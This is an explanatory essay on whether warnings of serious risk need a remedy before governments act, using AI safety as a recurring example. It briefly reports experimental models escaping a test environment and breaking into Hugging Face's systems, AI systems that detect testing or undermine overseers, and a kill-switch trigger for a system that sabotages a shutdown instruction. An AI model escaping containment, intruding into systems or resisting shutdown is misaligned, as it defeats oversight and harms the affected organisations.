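# Must scientists who warn of a serious risk have a remedy before governments act?

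## What does it mean to ask for a remedy before acting on a warning?

Scientists often warn governments of a serious risk before anyone has proven the harm or knows how to prevent it. A common reply is "what do you want us to do about it?" Sometimes that reply reflects a firmer view, the remedy requirement: a government is not justified in acting on a warning until a workable remedy is available. People have argued over this requirement in connection with industrial chemicals, tobacco, epidemics and the climate, and are now arguing over it in connection with artificial intelligence (AI).

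AI safety research studies how to measure the risks of AI systems, build systems that behave as their makers intend, keep control of them in use, and prepare society for the failures that still occur. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, divides the field in roughly this way. Some researchers in the field warn that people could lose control of future systems, and politicians who hear the warning want to know what they should do about it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes the briefings she gave in the United Kingdom for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted her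 to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She thought the question was fair, and now brings up possible next steps much earlier.

A legislator who asks for a remedy may accept the warning and want to know what to do, or may be refusing to act until a remedy exists. The parliamentarian in the story wanted to know what to do. García Martínez's earlier *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* suggests that a fair number of legislators will act without a remedy. One in three of those she had met by May 2025 signed a public statement that called for regulation of the most powerful AI systems and offered no technical fix. However, the campaign made this count itself, the legislators had all agreed to a meeting, and she had no comparison group of legislators who heard the warning without a request attached. Signing a statement is also much easier than passing a law.

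### Warning, evidence, remedy, action

Arguments about the remedy requirement go wrong when they confuse early warnings, evidence, remedies and policy action. An early warning is a public claim by scientists that a serious harm is likely or possible, made while the harm is still unproven or not yet widespread. Evidence is whatever bears on whether that claim is true. If later evidence shows that the harm was unreal, or far smaller than the scientists claimed, the warning was a false alarm. A remedy is a measure that experts know will remove or greatly reduce the risk at a bearable cost, such as a safe substitute for a dangerous chemical. Policy action is anything a government does in response to a warning. It is much broader than remedies because it also includes interim measures, which limit exposure, slow an activity or gather information while no full remedy exists.

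The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) makes similar distinctions. It explains how the European Union should use the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. In the Commission's account, scientists evaluate the risk and say how uncertain they are. Politicians then decide whether to act, because how much risk a society should accept is a political judgement. The choice of a measure comes only after that decision. The Commission adds that doing nothing can be a legitimate response, so on this view a credible warning obliges a government to decide whether to act but does not determine the decision.

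In AI, too, some risks have remedies that policy has not fully put to use, while others still lack established remedies. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore agenda that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. On sexual images of children, they call the science comparatively mature and say the main difficulty lies in standards and adoption. A good part of that remedy exists, but policy lags behind it. But methods for dealing with AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them, or that can undermine the people overseeing them, are still a research problem.

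### Two requirements that do not depend on each other

The remedy requirement is easily mistaken for the evidence requirement, the view that policy action is not justified until scientists have shown the risk to a stated standard of proof. People who resist a warning often hold both and switch between them in a single conversation. The two are independent, because a risk that is beyond dispute can lack a remedy and a doubtful one can have a very cheap remedy. The table sorts four cases by whether they meet each requirement. Its two cases from outside AI appear in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a long review of how governments treated such warnings.

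| | Remedy at hand | No full remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk well shown** | Lead in petrol: unleaded fuel does the same job. Neither requirement stands in the way. | Misuse of AI models that anyone can download: incidents are on record, but users can strip out the safeguards. Only the remedy requirement stands in the way. |
| **Risk uncertain** | Mobile phones and brain tumours, as the question stood in 2013: a headset keeps the phone away from the head. Only the evidence requirement stands in the way. | Loss of control over AI far more capable than today's. Both requirements stand in the way. |

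Progress in proving a risk therefore does not help in finding a remedy, or the reverse. For example, more proof that people misuse downloadable AI models will not produce a safeguard that users cannot remove, and a cheap headset does not show whether phones cause tumours.

One critic of a bill in the United States Congress objected to both the evidence and the remedy. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous system. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, granted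 that the breach raised real security concerns. But he described the culprit as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it", which on his reading makes the incident a poor example of a machine acting on its own. He also thought it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop intrusions of this kind immediately. A second and worse breach might answer his objection about the evidence, but only a demonstration that an ordered shutdown works in time could answer his objection about the remedy.

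The precautionary principle removes only one of the two requirements, proof of the risk. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the European Commission quotes, rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Governments still need a measure that is worth its cost, so a person can fully accept the principle and still ask what the measure is.

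Something similar is true of the "evidence dilemma", a phrase now common in AI policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it to mean that governments that act too early may entrench interventions that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The name refers only to evidence, but the worry about interventions that do not work is at least half a worry about remedies. How much evidence governments should ask for about AI is a separate dispute, but no amount of evidence about the risk would settle which interventions work.

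### From research grants to permanent bans

"Acting on a warning" covers measures of very different weight, and the remedy requirement looks much better against some of them than against others.

Funding research is the least demanding way for a government to act on a warning. It can appeal even to people who reject the warning. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told members of Congress "I don't think it's going to kill us" and then, Newsday reported, urged the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously. Monitoring is only slightly more demanding. The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from its first set of historical cases, and the second was to provide long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

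Disclosure duties, which come next, require firms to tell the authorities or the public what they know. In the House, the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Such rules are process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they document and disclose, whereas substantive regulation limits what developers may build, sell or do with a product.

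Emergency powers that a government prepares now and uses only if something goes wrong fall near the middle. The Kill Switch Act is an example. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large developers would have to keep the technical means to disable their systems. Officials could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or its unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might limit access or computing power before suspending a system. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

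A partial restriction takes effect immediately but covers only some uses, users or quantities. The European Commission mentions provisional limits, tighter controls and reduced exposure. Technology-forcing regulation also roughly fits this category. The government sets a target that existing technology cannot meet, and firms have to develop the means to meet it. The rule therefore comes before the remedy, which is the reverse of the order under a remedy requirement.

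A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, by agreement or by law, and a permanent ban has no end date. In AI politics the distinction is unclear. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future", which could turn out to be temporary or permanent. According to IAPP, Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill that would combine a ban on developing superintelligence with a broader pause on AI development.

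Requiring a remedy before taking even the lightest actions in this range is close to self-defeating. Governments usually pay for research because nobody has a remedy, so a government that withholds the money until one exists would fund the search only after it had succeeded. The requirement creates nearly the same problem for monitoring and disclosure, which produce information people could use to design a remedy or find out that they don't need one. If the warning turns out to be false, these measures will have wasted some money and paperwork.

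A ban, by contrast, takes a product or practice away from everyone who uses it or would have used it, and if there is no substitute, they go without. If the ban rests on a mistake, or the practice just moves elsewhere, people lose a great deal and may gain no protection. So it is reasonable to ask anyone who proposes a ban whether it would work and what people would do instead. The European Commission similarly says that measures should be proportionate, be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and give way to less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well. It also says that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

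For almost any hazard that people create, one crude measure is available from the start, which is to stop creating it. When critics say that a warning comes with no remedy, they usually mean that stopping would cost too much, or that not everyone would stop. These may be good objections, but they are claims that people can examine and dispute, and the phrase "there is no solution" tends to hide them.

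Thierer also complained in Reason that a mandated standard can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet but don't try to exceed. If he is right, even a light rule could do some harm, so governments need some reason to think that even a disclosure duty will help before they impose one.

### Three versions of the requirement

People who want a remedy before acting on a warning differ widely on how complete it must be and who must supply it. Under the strictest version of the requirement, a complete technical fix must exist before a government does anything. Under a milder version, a measure with a reasonable chance of helping is enough. A separate version requires whoever gives the warning to supply the remedy too.

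Few public policies would be adopted if they had to fix a problem completely. Seat belts, for example, do not prevent crashes, and some people who wear them die. The European Commission says that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk, because zero risk rarely exists. Demanding a complete fix is more reasonable where a partial measure might achieve almost nothing. Once a developer has released a model for download, for example, one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to everybody else. Bengio and colleagues accept in the Singapore agenda that nobody can rely on prevention alone in that situation. They turn instead to measures that reduce the damage, such as patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It would be odd to refuse these measures because none of them is a complete fix.

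The demand for a reasonable chance of success is hard to reject. It is close to what "cost-effective" means in the Rio Declaration, and is the natural way to read Thierer's doubts about the kill switch. Those doubts deserve a detailed answer, and some of the details are awkward for the bill's supporters. Broadband Breakfast points out that, as introduced, the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, while the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The new powers might well not have applied to the breach that prompted them. The demand also leaves open how good a chance is good enough. That depends on what the measure costs and how bad the harm would be, so a hunch can be enough to justify a research programme, while a moratorium needs a much stronger case.

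Requiring the person who warns of a hazard to supply the remedy ignores an ordinary division of labour. The people who detect a hazard are seldom the ones who can fix it, and neither group can pass a law. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer did not make refrigerants. Scientific bodies often keep to this division deliberately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues set out the evidence on AI risks and make no specific policy recommendations, and the Singapore agenda carries a notice that it is not a policy document. Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would require companies to build a means of shutdown, and Homeland Security would decide when to use it. Some laws go further and put the burden on the producer. The European Commission notes that where a product needs approval before sale, the authorities treat it as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show that it is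 safe.

AI fits this picture less well than chemistry does. Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, and the contributors to the Singapore agenda include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is fair to ask them what they would do differently, more so than to ask an atmospheric chemist to design a refrigerator. But if they have no good answer, that is a reason to ask other people as well and to fund the search for one. Their lack of an answer does not show that the risk is small or that a government can do nothing useful in the meantime.

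## Why might a warning need a remedy before anyone acts on it?

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave perhaps the best intellectual support for the remedy requirement, although he was writing about government programmes in general, not scientific warnings. In *Policy Analysis is What Information Systems are Not*, a chapter of his book on policy analysis, Wildavsky (1979) argued that a problem in that field "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution". On his view, a difficulty becomes a problem once somebody has an idea of what to do about it and thinks the attempt worthwhile. He could not go to Mars, for example, but he called this a longing rather than a problem. Nor could he explain how the tides move the stock market, but he did not count that as a problem unless he had a hypothesis about how to influence whatever connected them.

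Wildavsky added that a solution belongs to an organisation, whose incentives supply the will to act. This is sensible advice for anyone delivering a warning. If scientists tell a health ministry only that a chemical may cause cancer, the ministry has no measure to cost and nobody to give the job to. If they also suggest taking the chemical out of house paint, officials can ask what that would cost, who would enforce it and how many people it would protect.

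But Wildavsky's condition is weaker than the remedy requirement. He wanted a proposed solution, and in the example of the tides a hypothesis is enough, whereas the remedy requirement is met only by a measure that already works. He also used "problem" in a technical sense, to mean something a policy analyst can usefully work on. An incurable disease is not a problem in this sense until somebody thinks of a treatment to try, even though it kills people. Even a scientist who warns of a hazard and asks only for money to study it has met Wildavsky's condition, since research councils exist to take on such work.

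### When the remedy becomes the problem

Wildavsky had another reason for caution, which he called the "Law of Large Solutions". As the political scientist B. Guy Peters explains in his introduction to the 2018 reissue of Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, a large intervention changes the conditions around it, which creates a need for further policies, and those call for still more. In the end people may worry more about the solution than about the original problem. Peters thinks even simple measures disappoint. For example, a new road makes room for more cars, and congestion hardly changes.

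The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a similar argument in 1973 about "wicked problems". According to Levine's summary in *wicked problems, and excuses*, they argued that any solution to such a problem sets off waves of consequences over a practically unlimited time, and that governments cannot learn by trial and error because each attempt changes the world permanently. If Rittel and Webber are right, a government that responds to a warning with a measure it only half understands is taking a bigger gamble than it may realise. Some measures have done serious harm themselves.

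The Law of Large Solutions also poses a problem for the remedy requirement, because it applies to every large remedy, including those that experts consider proven. If all of them create new problems, a government that waits for a complete solution will wait for ever. One lesson Peters draws from Wildavsky is that governments at best lessen problems. Peters also insists that Wildavsky's scepticism was not mere negativity, since Wildavsky wanted governments to design policies carefully and learn from failure. Similarly, according to a 2022 post on the London School of Economics (LSE) Impact Blog, wicked problems may have no short-term solution, but there are ways to understand and manage them better.

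It is probably better to read the law as an argument for small first steps that a government can reverse. The law also covers only government action. A company that puts a new chemical into millions of homes also intervenes in society on a large scale, and its product can set off a series of consequences as a policy can.

### Duties and abilities

Moral philosophers have a principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can": people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Nobody is at fault for failing to stop an earthquake. A defender of the remedy requirement can build a short argument on this principle:

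1. If a government ought to prevent a harm, it is able to prevent it.
2. Without a remedy, a government is not able to prevent the harm.
3. So a government without a remedy has no duty to prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns only the duty to prevent the harm. A government that cannot prevent a harm may still be able to reduce it, tell people about it or pay for research, and the principle does not excuse it from any of these, just as a doctor who cannot cure a patient still has to treat the pain. The remedy requirement is also about whether a government is justified in acting, which is different from whether it has a duty to act. A government can be justified in doing many things that it has no duty to do, so even a complete excuse for inaction would not make action wrong.

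The second premise is also doubtful, because "able" has more than one meaning. A person who does not know a safe's combination cannot open it tonight, but might be able to after searching for the combination. Many hazards similarly lack a remedy only because of missing information that research might supply. People are also often to blame for an inability they could have avoided. A lifeguard who never learned to swim cannot save a drowning child, but we blame him for taking the job. Likewise, a government that refused to pay for research has little excuse if it later says it had no remedy. When people create a hazard themselves, they can usually stop, so the dispute is about the cost of stopping.

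### The cost of political attention

Limited resources are a better reason to require a remedy than a government's inability to act without one. A legislature can deal with only so many bills in a session, and a ministry can write only so many rules. Peters notes that anyone who evaluates a policy has to consider what the same resources could have done elsewhere. A law that does nothing about the hazard it was meant to address still uses up time, money and goodwill that could have gone to another law.

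Politicians also have reasons to choose badly when a warning comes without a remedy. Peters writes that people who promise only a small improvement do badly in politics, so advocates promise to solve the problem, sometimes knowing that they won't. According to the LSE Impact Blog, politicians often prefer a quick fix, and leaders will try to impose their own favourite solution, for instance to please their supporters. Scientists who leave the choice of measure entirely to others may therefore get one they would never have recommended. If it fails, people could become less willing to listen to the next warning.

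This is a serious argument against expensive, conspicuous measures that are unlikely to work. It has little force against a research grant or a monitoring programme, which takes up hardly any of a legislature's time. Waiting can also use up attention, since a hazard that becomes an emergency may occupy a government for years. Comparing action with waiting means weighing how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, as in expected-value reasoning.

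### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential account of how issues get from public discussion to government action. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, events and statistics draw officials' attention to some conditions and away from others. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals and narrow them to a short list. The political stream includes elections and the national mood. Policy changes when people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs join the three streams while a "policy window" is open, for example after a disaster or a change of government.

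Zittoun (2013), in *From the Garbage Can Model to the Theory of Recycling*, traces the idea to Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who found in a 1972 study that organisations often have a solution first and attach it to a problem later. Kingdon likewise wrote that advocates develop proposals and then wait for suitable problems. For example, a ministry that has wanted a new border agency for years may offer it as the answer to an epidemic one year and to a smuggling scandal the next.

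Kingdon's account gives scientists a good practical reason to have a proposal ready. Public attention to a problem rises and falls quickly, while proposals develop slowly, and Zittoun infers that problems and proposals are seldom matched successfully. If scientists warn a government without a proposal, people may have stopped paying attention by the time somebody drafts one.

However, Kingdon's account explains when governments act and does not address whether they should. Many good policies were justified for years before a window opened for them. The presence of a solution also does not show that action is wise, because the solution may be there because its backers persisted or because someone devised it for another problem. Kingdon also counts any proposal that people in the field take seriously as a "solution", so a plan for monitoring or a moratorium can qualify as well as a technical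 fix.

If anything, Kingdon's account weighs against the strictest version of the requirement. Windows are short and proposals take a long time to mature, so a government that funds no work on remedies until a hazard becomes urgent will probably have nothing ready when it does. Even a ready proposal can fail because, in Zittoun's view, people have to argue that it fits the problem, and others can reject the argument. Zittoun complains that researchers have said much about why some problems reach the agenda but very little about why attempts to attach a solution to them fail.

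### Remedies that make people doubt the warning

So far, requiring a remedy has looked like good tactical advice, though not a sound rule for when action is justified. But if people dislike the proposed remedy, they may be less willing to believe the warning.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, reported four studies of this effect. They suspected that many Republicans in the United States doubted climate science because they disliked the policies usually proposed alongside it. In one experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then evaluated a climate policy that relied on a carbon tax or other regulation, while others evaluated one that relied on the free market, such as innovation in green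 technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those given the regulatory policy agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those given the market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

The effect appeared on both sides. In a study of violent home break-ins, participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Troy Campbell, quoted by Duke University, said that, logically, a proposed solution should not influence belief in the problem. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) treated "solution aversion" as a new name for something already familiar in climate politics.

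The experiments were small. Duke gives samples of 120 to 188 people and notes that larger ones would give a clearer picture. If the climate experiment had 188 participants, half of them Republicans, and the Republicans were split evenly between the two policies, each percentage would be based on about 47 people. The 33-point gap would then have a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. On those assumptions an effect is likely, but the gap could be as small as about 14 points or as large as about 52.

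The climate comparison also involved only two remedies, with no group that read the warning alone, so it does not show whether scientists would do better to leave the remedy out. The participants who doubted the figure were not necessarily irrational, because someone who reads a scientific claim next to a proposal for a new tax may suspect that somebody chose the claim to win support for the tax.

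There is some evidence for that kind of suspicion. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found in 2020 that people tended to trust climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do about the climate, according to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large experiment in the United States. If so, even a fairly general call for action can make people trust scientists less.

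### Fear with and without reassurance

Research on fear appeals supports offering a remedy with a warning. Fear appeals try to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they do not do what the message recommends. Several theories hold that these messages work only if they include an "efficacy statement", which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can take it. According to these theories, frightened people may otherwise avoid or dismiss the message.

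Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested these theories in a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who saw a fear appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100.

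In their meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found evidence that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement. The data did not support the stronger prediction that such messages backfire, leaving people less inclined to take the recommended action than if they had not seen the message. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals of any kind backfire.

That result is encouraging for scientists who have a warning and no remedy, but it does not quite cover their case, because a fear appeal by definition recommends something. A tetanus leaflet without an efficacy statement still tells people to get vaccinated, and leaves out only that the vaccine works or is easy to get. A scientist who warns of a danger and says that nobody knows how to prevent it has no such step to recommend. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors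 after all* (2015) also notes that the studies generally compared more frightening content with less frightening content, rather than frightened people with calm ones. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. They found that fear appeals had more influence when they said that the recommended action works (response efficacy). Telling people that they were capable of the action (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that it was not very effective.

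The first of these findings is good evidence that a credible remedy strengthens a warning, but it does not independently confirm the 2015 result. Albarracín worked on both analyses, and the later one reused 54 percent of the earlier one's sample. The finding on self-efficacy is less settled. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that examined what people actually came to believe. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations in studies that raised only people's confidence in the action, and 0.98 in studies that also raised their confidence in themselves. The larger figure rests on only seven comparisons, but confidence in oneself may matter, and a sentence in a leaflet may do little to create it.

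Most of this research concerns people who can protect themselves, for example with sunscreen or a vaccination. Climate messages are closer to the warnings governments receive, because the reader can do little alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported two experiments suggesting that dire messages reduce belief in global warming by threatening people's faith that the world is just and orderly. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they presented the problem as unsolvable and reduced it when they presented the problem as solvable, according to the summary of that work in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021).

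This finding should not carry much weight on its own, although it would be the best direct support for attaching a remedy to a warning if it held up. Willer and colleagues, who include both original researchers, say the first studies had too little statistical power. They proposed replications with 6,860 participants in all, but their proposal reports no results.

A much larger experiment has since compared climate messages. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that nearly 250 researchers recruited more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. In an informal account on Resilience, members of the team say that messages of doom tended to get people to post on social media rather than do anything more demanding. This fits the worry that fear without a remedy leads to talk instead of action. However, the experiment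 does not isolate the effect of lacking a remedy, because messages of doom also differ from other messages in other ways.

### Helping a warning or discrediting it

An attached remedy can therefore make a warning more persuasive or less believable. The kind of remedy may explain the difference. In a typical fear appeal, the remedy is something readers can do to protect themselves, such as wearing sunscreen, which few people oppose on political grounds. In the solution-aversion experiments, it was a public policy that some participants opposed on principle. A remedy probably helps when the audience expects it to work and finds it acceptable, and hurts when it offends their values or threatens their interests. No experiment described here varied perceived effectiveness and acceptability together, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

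This suggests that people who deliver warnings should offer more than one possible measure, ideally measures that appeal to different political camps. They could instead present the evidence first and leave the choice of measure to a separate body, roughly as the European Commission's guidance on precaution does. Their audience is then less likely to reject the evidence because it dislikes a particular policy, but it may lose interest before it hears what it can do. Leticia García Martínez made the opposite choice when she began raising next steps earlier in her briefings of British parliamentarians. She may well be right to do so with that audience, since parliamentarians can act on a proposal.

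Requiring scientists to name a remedy before anyone will consider their evidence also has an effect its defenders may not intend, because it gives people who dislike the remedy a reason to doubt the evidence. An industry that expects to pay for the remedy has an especially strong motive to doubt it. A legislator who asks "what do you want us to do?" before deciding whether the risk is real should be aware that the answer could influence that decision.

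### Warnings that start a search

A defender of early action can also reply that the warning may have to come before the remedy. People seldom look hard for a remedy to a danger they have never heard of. A warning may attract researchers and money, and persuade a company that its product will soon need a replacement. If remedies often come about this way, ignoring warnings until a remedy exists will delay the remedy.

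The research behind Kingdon's account gives some reason to doubt that warnings start many searches for remedies. If solutions usually exist before the problems they are attached to, warnings mostly give existing ideas a new use. That could still be valuable, because an idea protects people only if someone applies it, but it is a weaker claim than saying that warnings lead to new remedies.

If warnings start the search for a remedy, research budgets, patents or staff devoted to one should grow after a warning and not before it. Timing alone would not be enough evidence, because the work might have been about to start anyway. A better test would compare similar products, firms or countries, only some of which had faced a warning. Company records could also show why managers began or dropped a research programme. The count would need to include warnings that led to no remedy, since a list of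 only successful searches would make almost any policy look good.

The evidence would also have to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of a law. Firms may ignore scientists for years and start work only when they expect a ban, which is why the chemical industry's behaviour around the ozone treaty is such an important case. The expected ban would then have done more than the warning to prompt the search for a remedy, and the remedy would exist because a government had been ready to act without one. If remedies appeared just as quickly where nobody had given a warning or threatened a rule, this reply to the requirement would fail.

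## When is it worth acting before a remedy exists?

A government has to decide what to do before anyone finds a remedy. The usual way to compare its choices is by expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Suppose a hazard has a 10 percent chance of being real and would cost society $1 billion if it is. The government could impose an interim restriction that costs $20 million and cuts the loss by 40 percent. It could also spend $5 million on research with a 50 percent chance of finding a remedy, which would cut the remaining loss by 90 percent.

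If the government does nothing, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100. The restriction lowers the expected loss to 60 and costs 20, for a total of 80. Research lowers the expected loss to 10 if it succeeds and leaves it at 100 if it fails. The average loss is then 55, and the research costs 5, for a total of 60. If the government does both, the restriction lowers the expected loss to 60, research lowers it further to an average of 33, and the two measures cost 25, for a total of 58.

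| | Hazard has a 10% chance of being real | Hazard has a 2% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Restriction alone | 80 | 32 |
| Research alone | 60 | 16 |
| Both | 58 | 31.6 |

In the first column, a government that did nothing until it had a remedy would face an expected cost of 100, rather than the 58 it could have had. One that paid for research and refused only the restriction would face 60, which is only slightly worse than 58. At 2 percent, it would be right to refuse the restriction, which would cost 20 and prevent an expected loss of only 8.

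The restriction alone breaks even when its cost, 20, equals the loss it is expected to prevent, 400p, where p is the probability that the hazard is real. That happens when p is 5 percent. Research alone costs 5 and prevents 45 percent of the loss on average, so it breaks even when p is about 1.1 percent.

The break-even point for the restriction rises once research is under way, because a remedy might prevent some of the same loss. The restriction then prevents an expected 220p instead of 400p, and is worth adding only if p is above about 9.1 percent. If the research were 90 percent likely to succeed, the break-even point would be about 26 percent. The case for a restriction is therefore stronger when a remedy is less likely. The remedy requirement reverses this, because under it governments hold back most firmly when no remedy is in sight.

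### What the example leaves out

In the example, the remedy arrives in time and costs nothing to use, and the results depend heavily on both assumptions. If the remedy came too late to prevent half of the loss, research alone would cost 82.5 at a probability of 10 percent, and both measures together would cost 71.5. The restriction would then be worth 11 on top of research, instead of 2. If the remedy arrived in time but cost 50 to apply, and the government had to apply it without knowing whether the hazard was real, the restriction alone would be the cheapest choice at 80, compared with 85 for research alone and 83 for both.

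The example also treats the two measures as independent. A restriction might push firms to look for a substitute, which would raise the chance that research succeeds, or it might stop the activity that researchers need to study. Firms might also evade the restriction or move abroad. Expected cost also doesn't show who bears the losses. A restriction that costs 20 in total could ruin one town while people elsewhere get the benefits.

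Finally, the government in the example makes one decision and never revises it, although real governments learn more about a hazard as time passes.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that when a decision cannot be reversed and better information is on the way, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

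The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, an owner who waits and then preserves the forest gets 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits and then clears it gets 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Preserving it for ever is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who compares only these two choices will recommend clearing. But an owner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. The quasi-option value is the 30 gained over clearing at once.

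Environmentalists have often used this argument for early action because pollution, like the clearing of a forest, can be hard to undo. But money spent on preventing pollution can also be impossible to recover. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, and whether to act early can depend on which matters more.

Suppose scientists will know halfway through the period whether the hazard in the earlier example is real, and ignore research on a remedy. In one version, the restriction requires firms to rebuild their factories, so they incur the full cost of 20 once they start. If the hazard is real, half of the loss comes before the scientists report and half after. A government that waits can still impose the restriction for the second half, and pays for it only if the hazard is real. The expected cost is 820p if it waits and 20 + 600p if it acts at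 once, so acting at once is worthwhile only if p is above about 9.1 percent, compared with 5 percent when there was no prospect of learning more.

In the other version, the restriction costs 10 for each half of the period and the government can lift it at any time. But nobody can recall the hazard, which might be a released organism, so the restriction works only if it is in place from the start. The expected cost is 1,000p if the government waits, and 10 + 610p if it acts at once and lifts the restriction if the news is good. Acting at once is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 2.6 percent. The prospect of the same scientific report weakens the case for early action when the cost of acting is irreversible, and strengthens it when the harm is irreversible.

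The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption suits a hazard that scientists can study in a laboratory. If they can learn about a product's dangers only by watching people use it, they may learn nothing from a complete halt, and a small, closely monitored release may be worth more.

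Option value is also easy to overrate. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world.

### Why better science later may mean less action now

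Even when a government can reverse everything it does, the prospect of learning more can affect how much it should do now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined a society that consumes a substance that may be toxic. The damage depends on the total consumed over two periods, much as climate damage depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. Gollier and colleagues asked whether a society that expects a more informative report should consume less in the first period.

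They found two opposing effects. Better information lets society choose its later consumption more wisely, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to sacrifice now. But its later exposure to the risk will also depend more on what it learns, which makes the future riskier and gives a cautious society reason to consume less now.

Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists describe these attitudes with a utility function v, which gives the value people place on each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues showed that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, better information justifies consuming less now only if P is at least 2A.

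For a common family of utility functions, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. The condition then holds only if γ is no more than 1. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same value however rich they are, and when γ is higher, doubling adds less for richer people. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold. In their simulations with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative report they tried cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 when society could not undo its earlier consumption. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, the best level rose.

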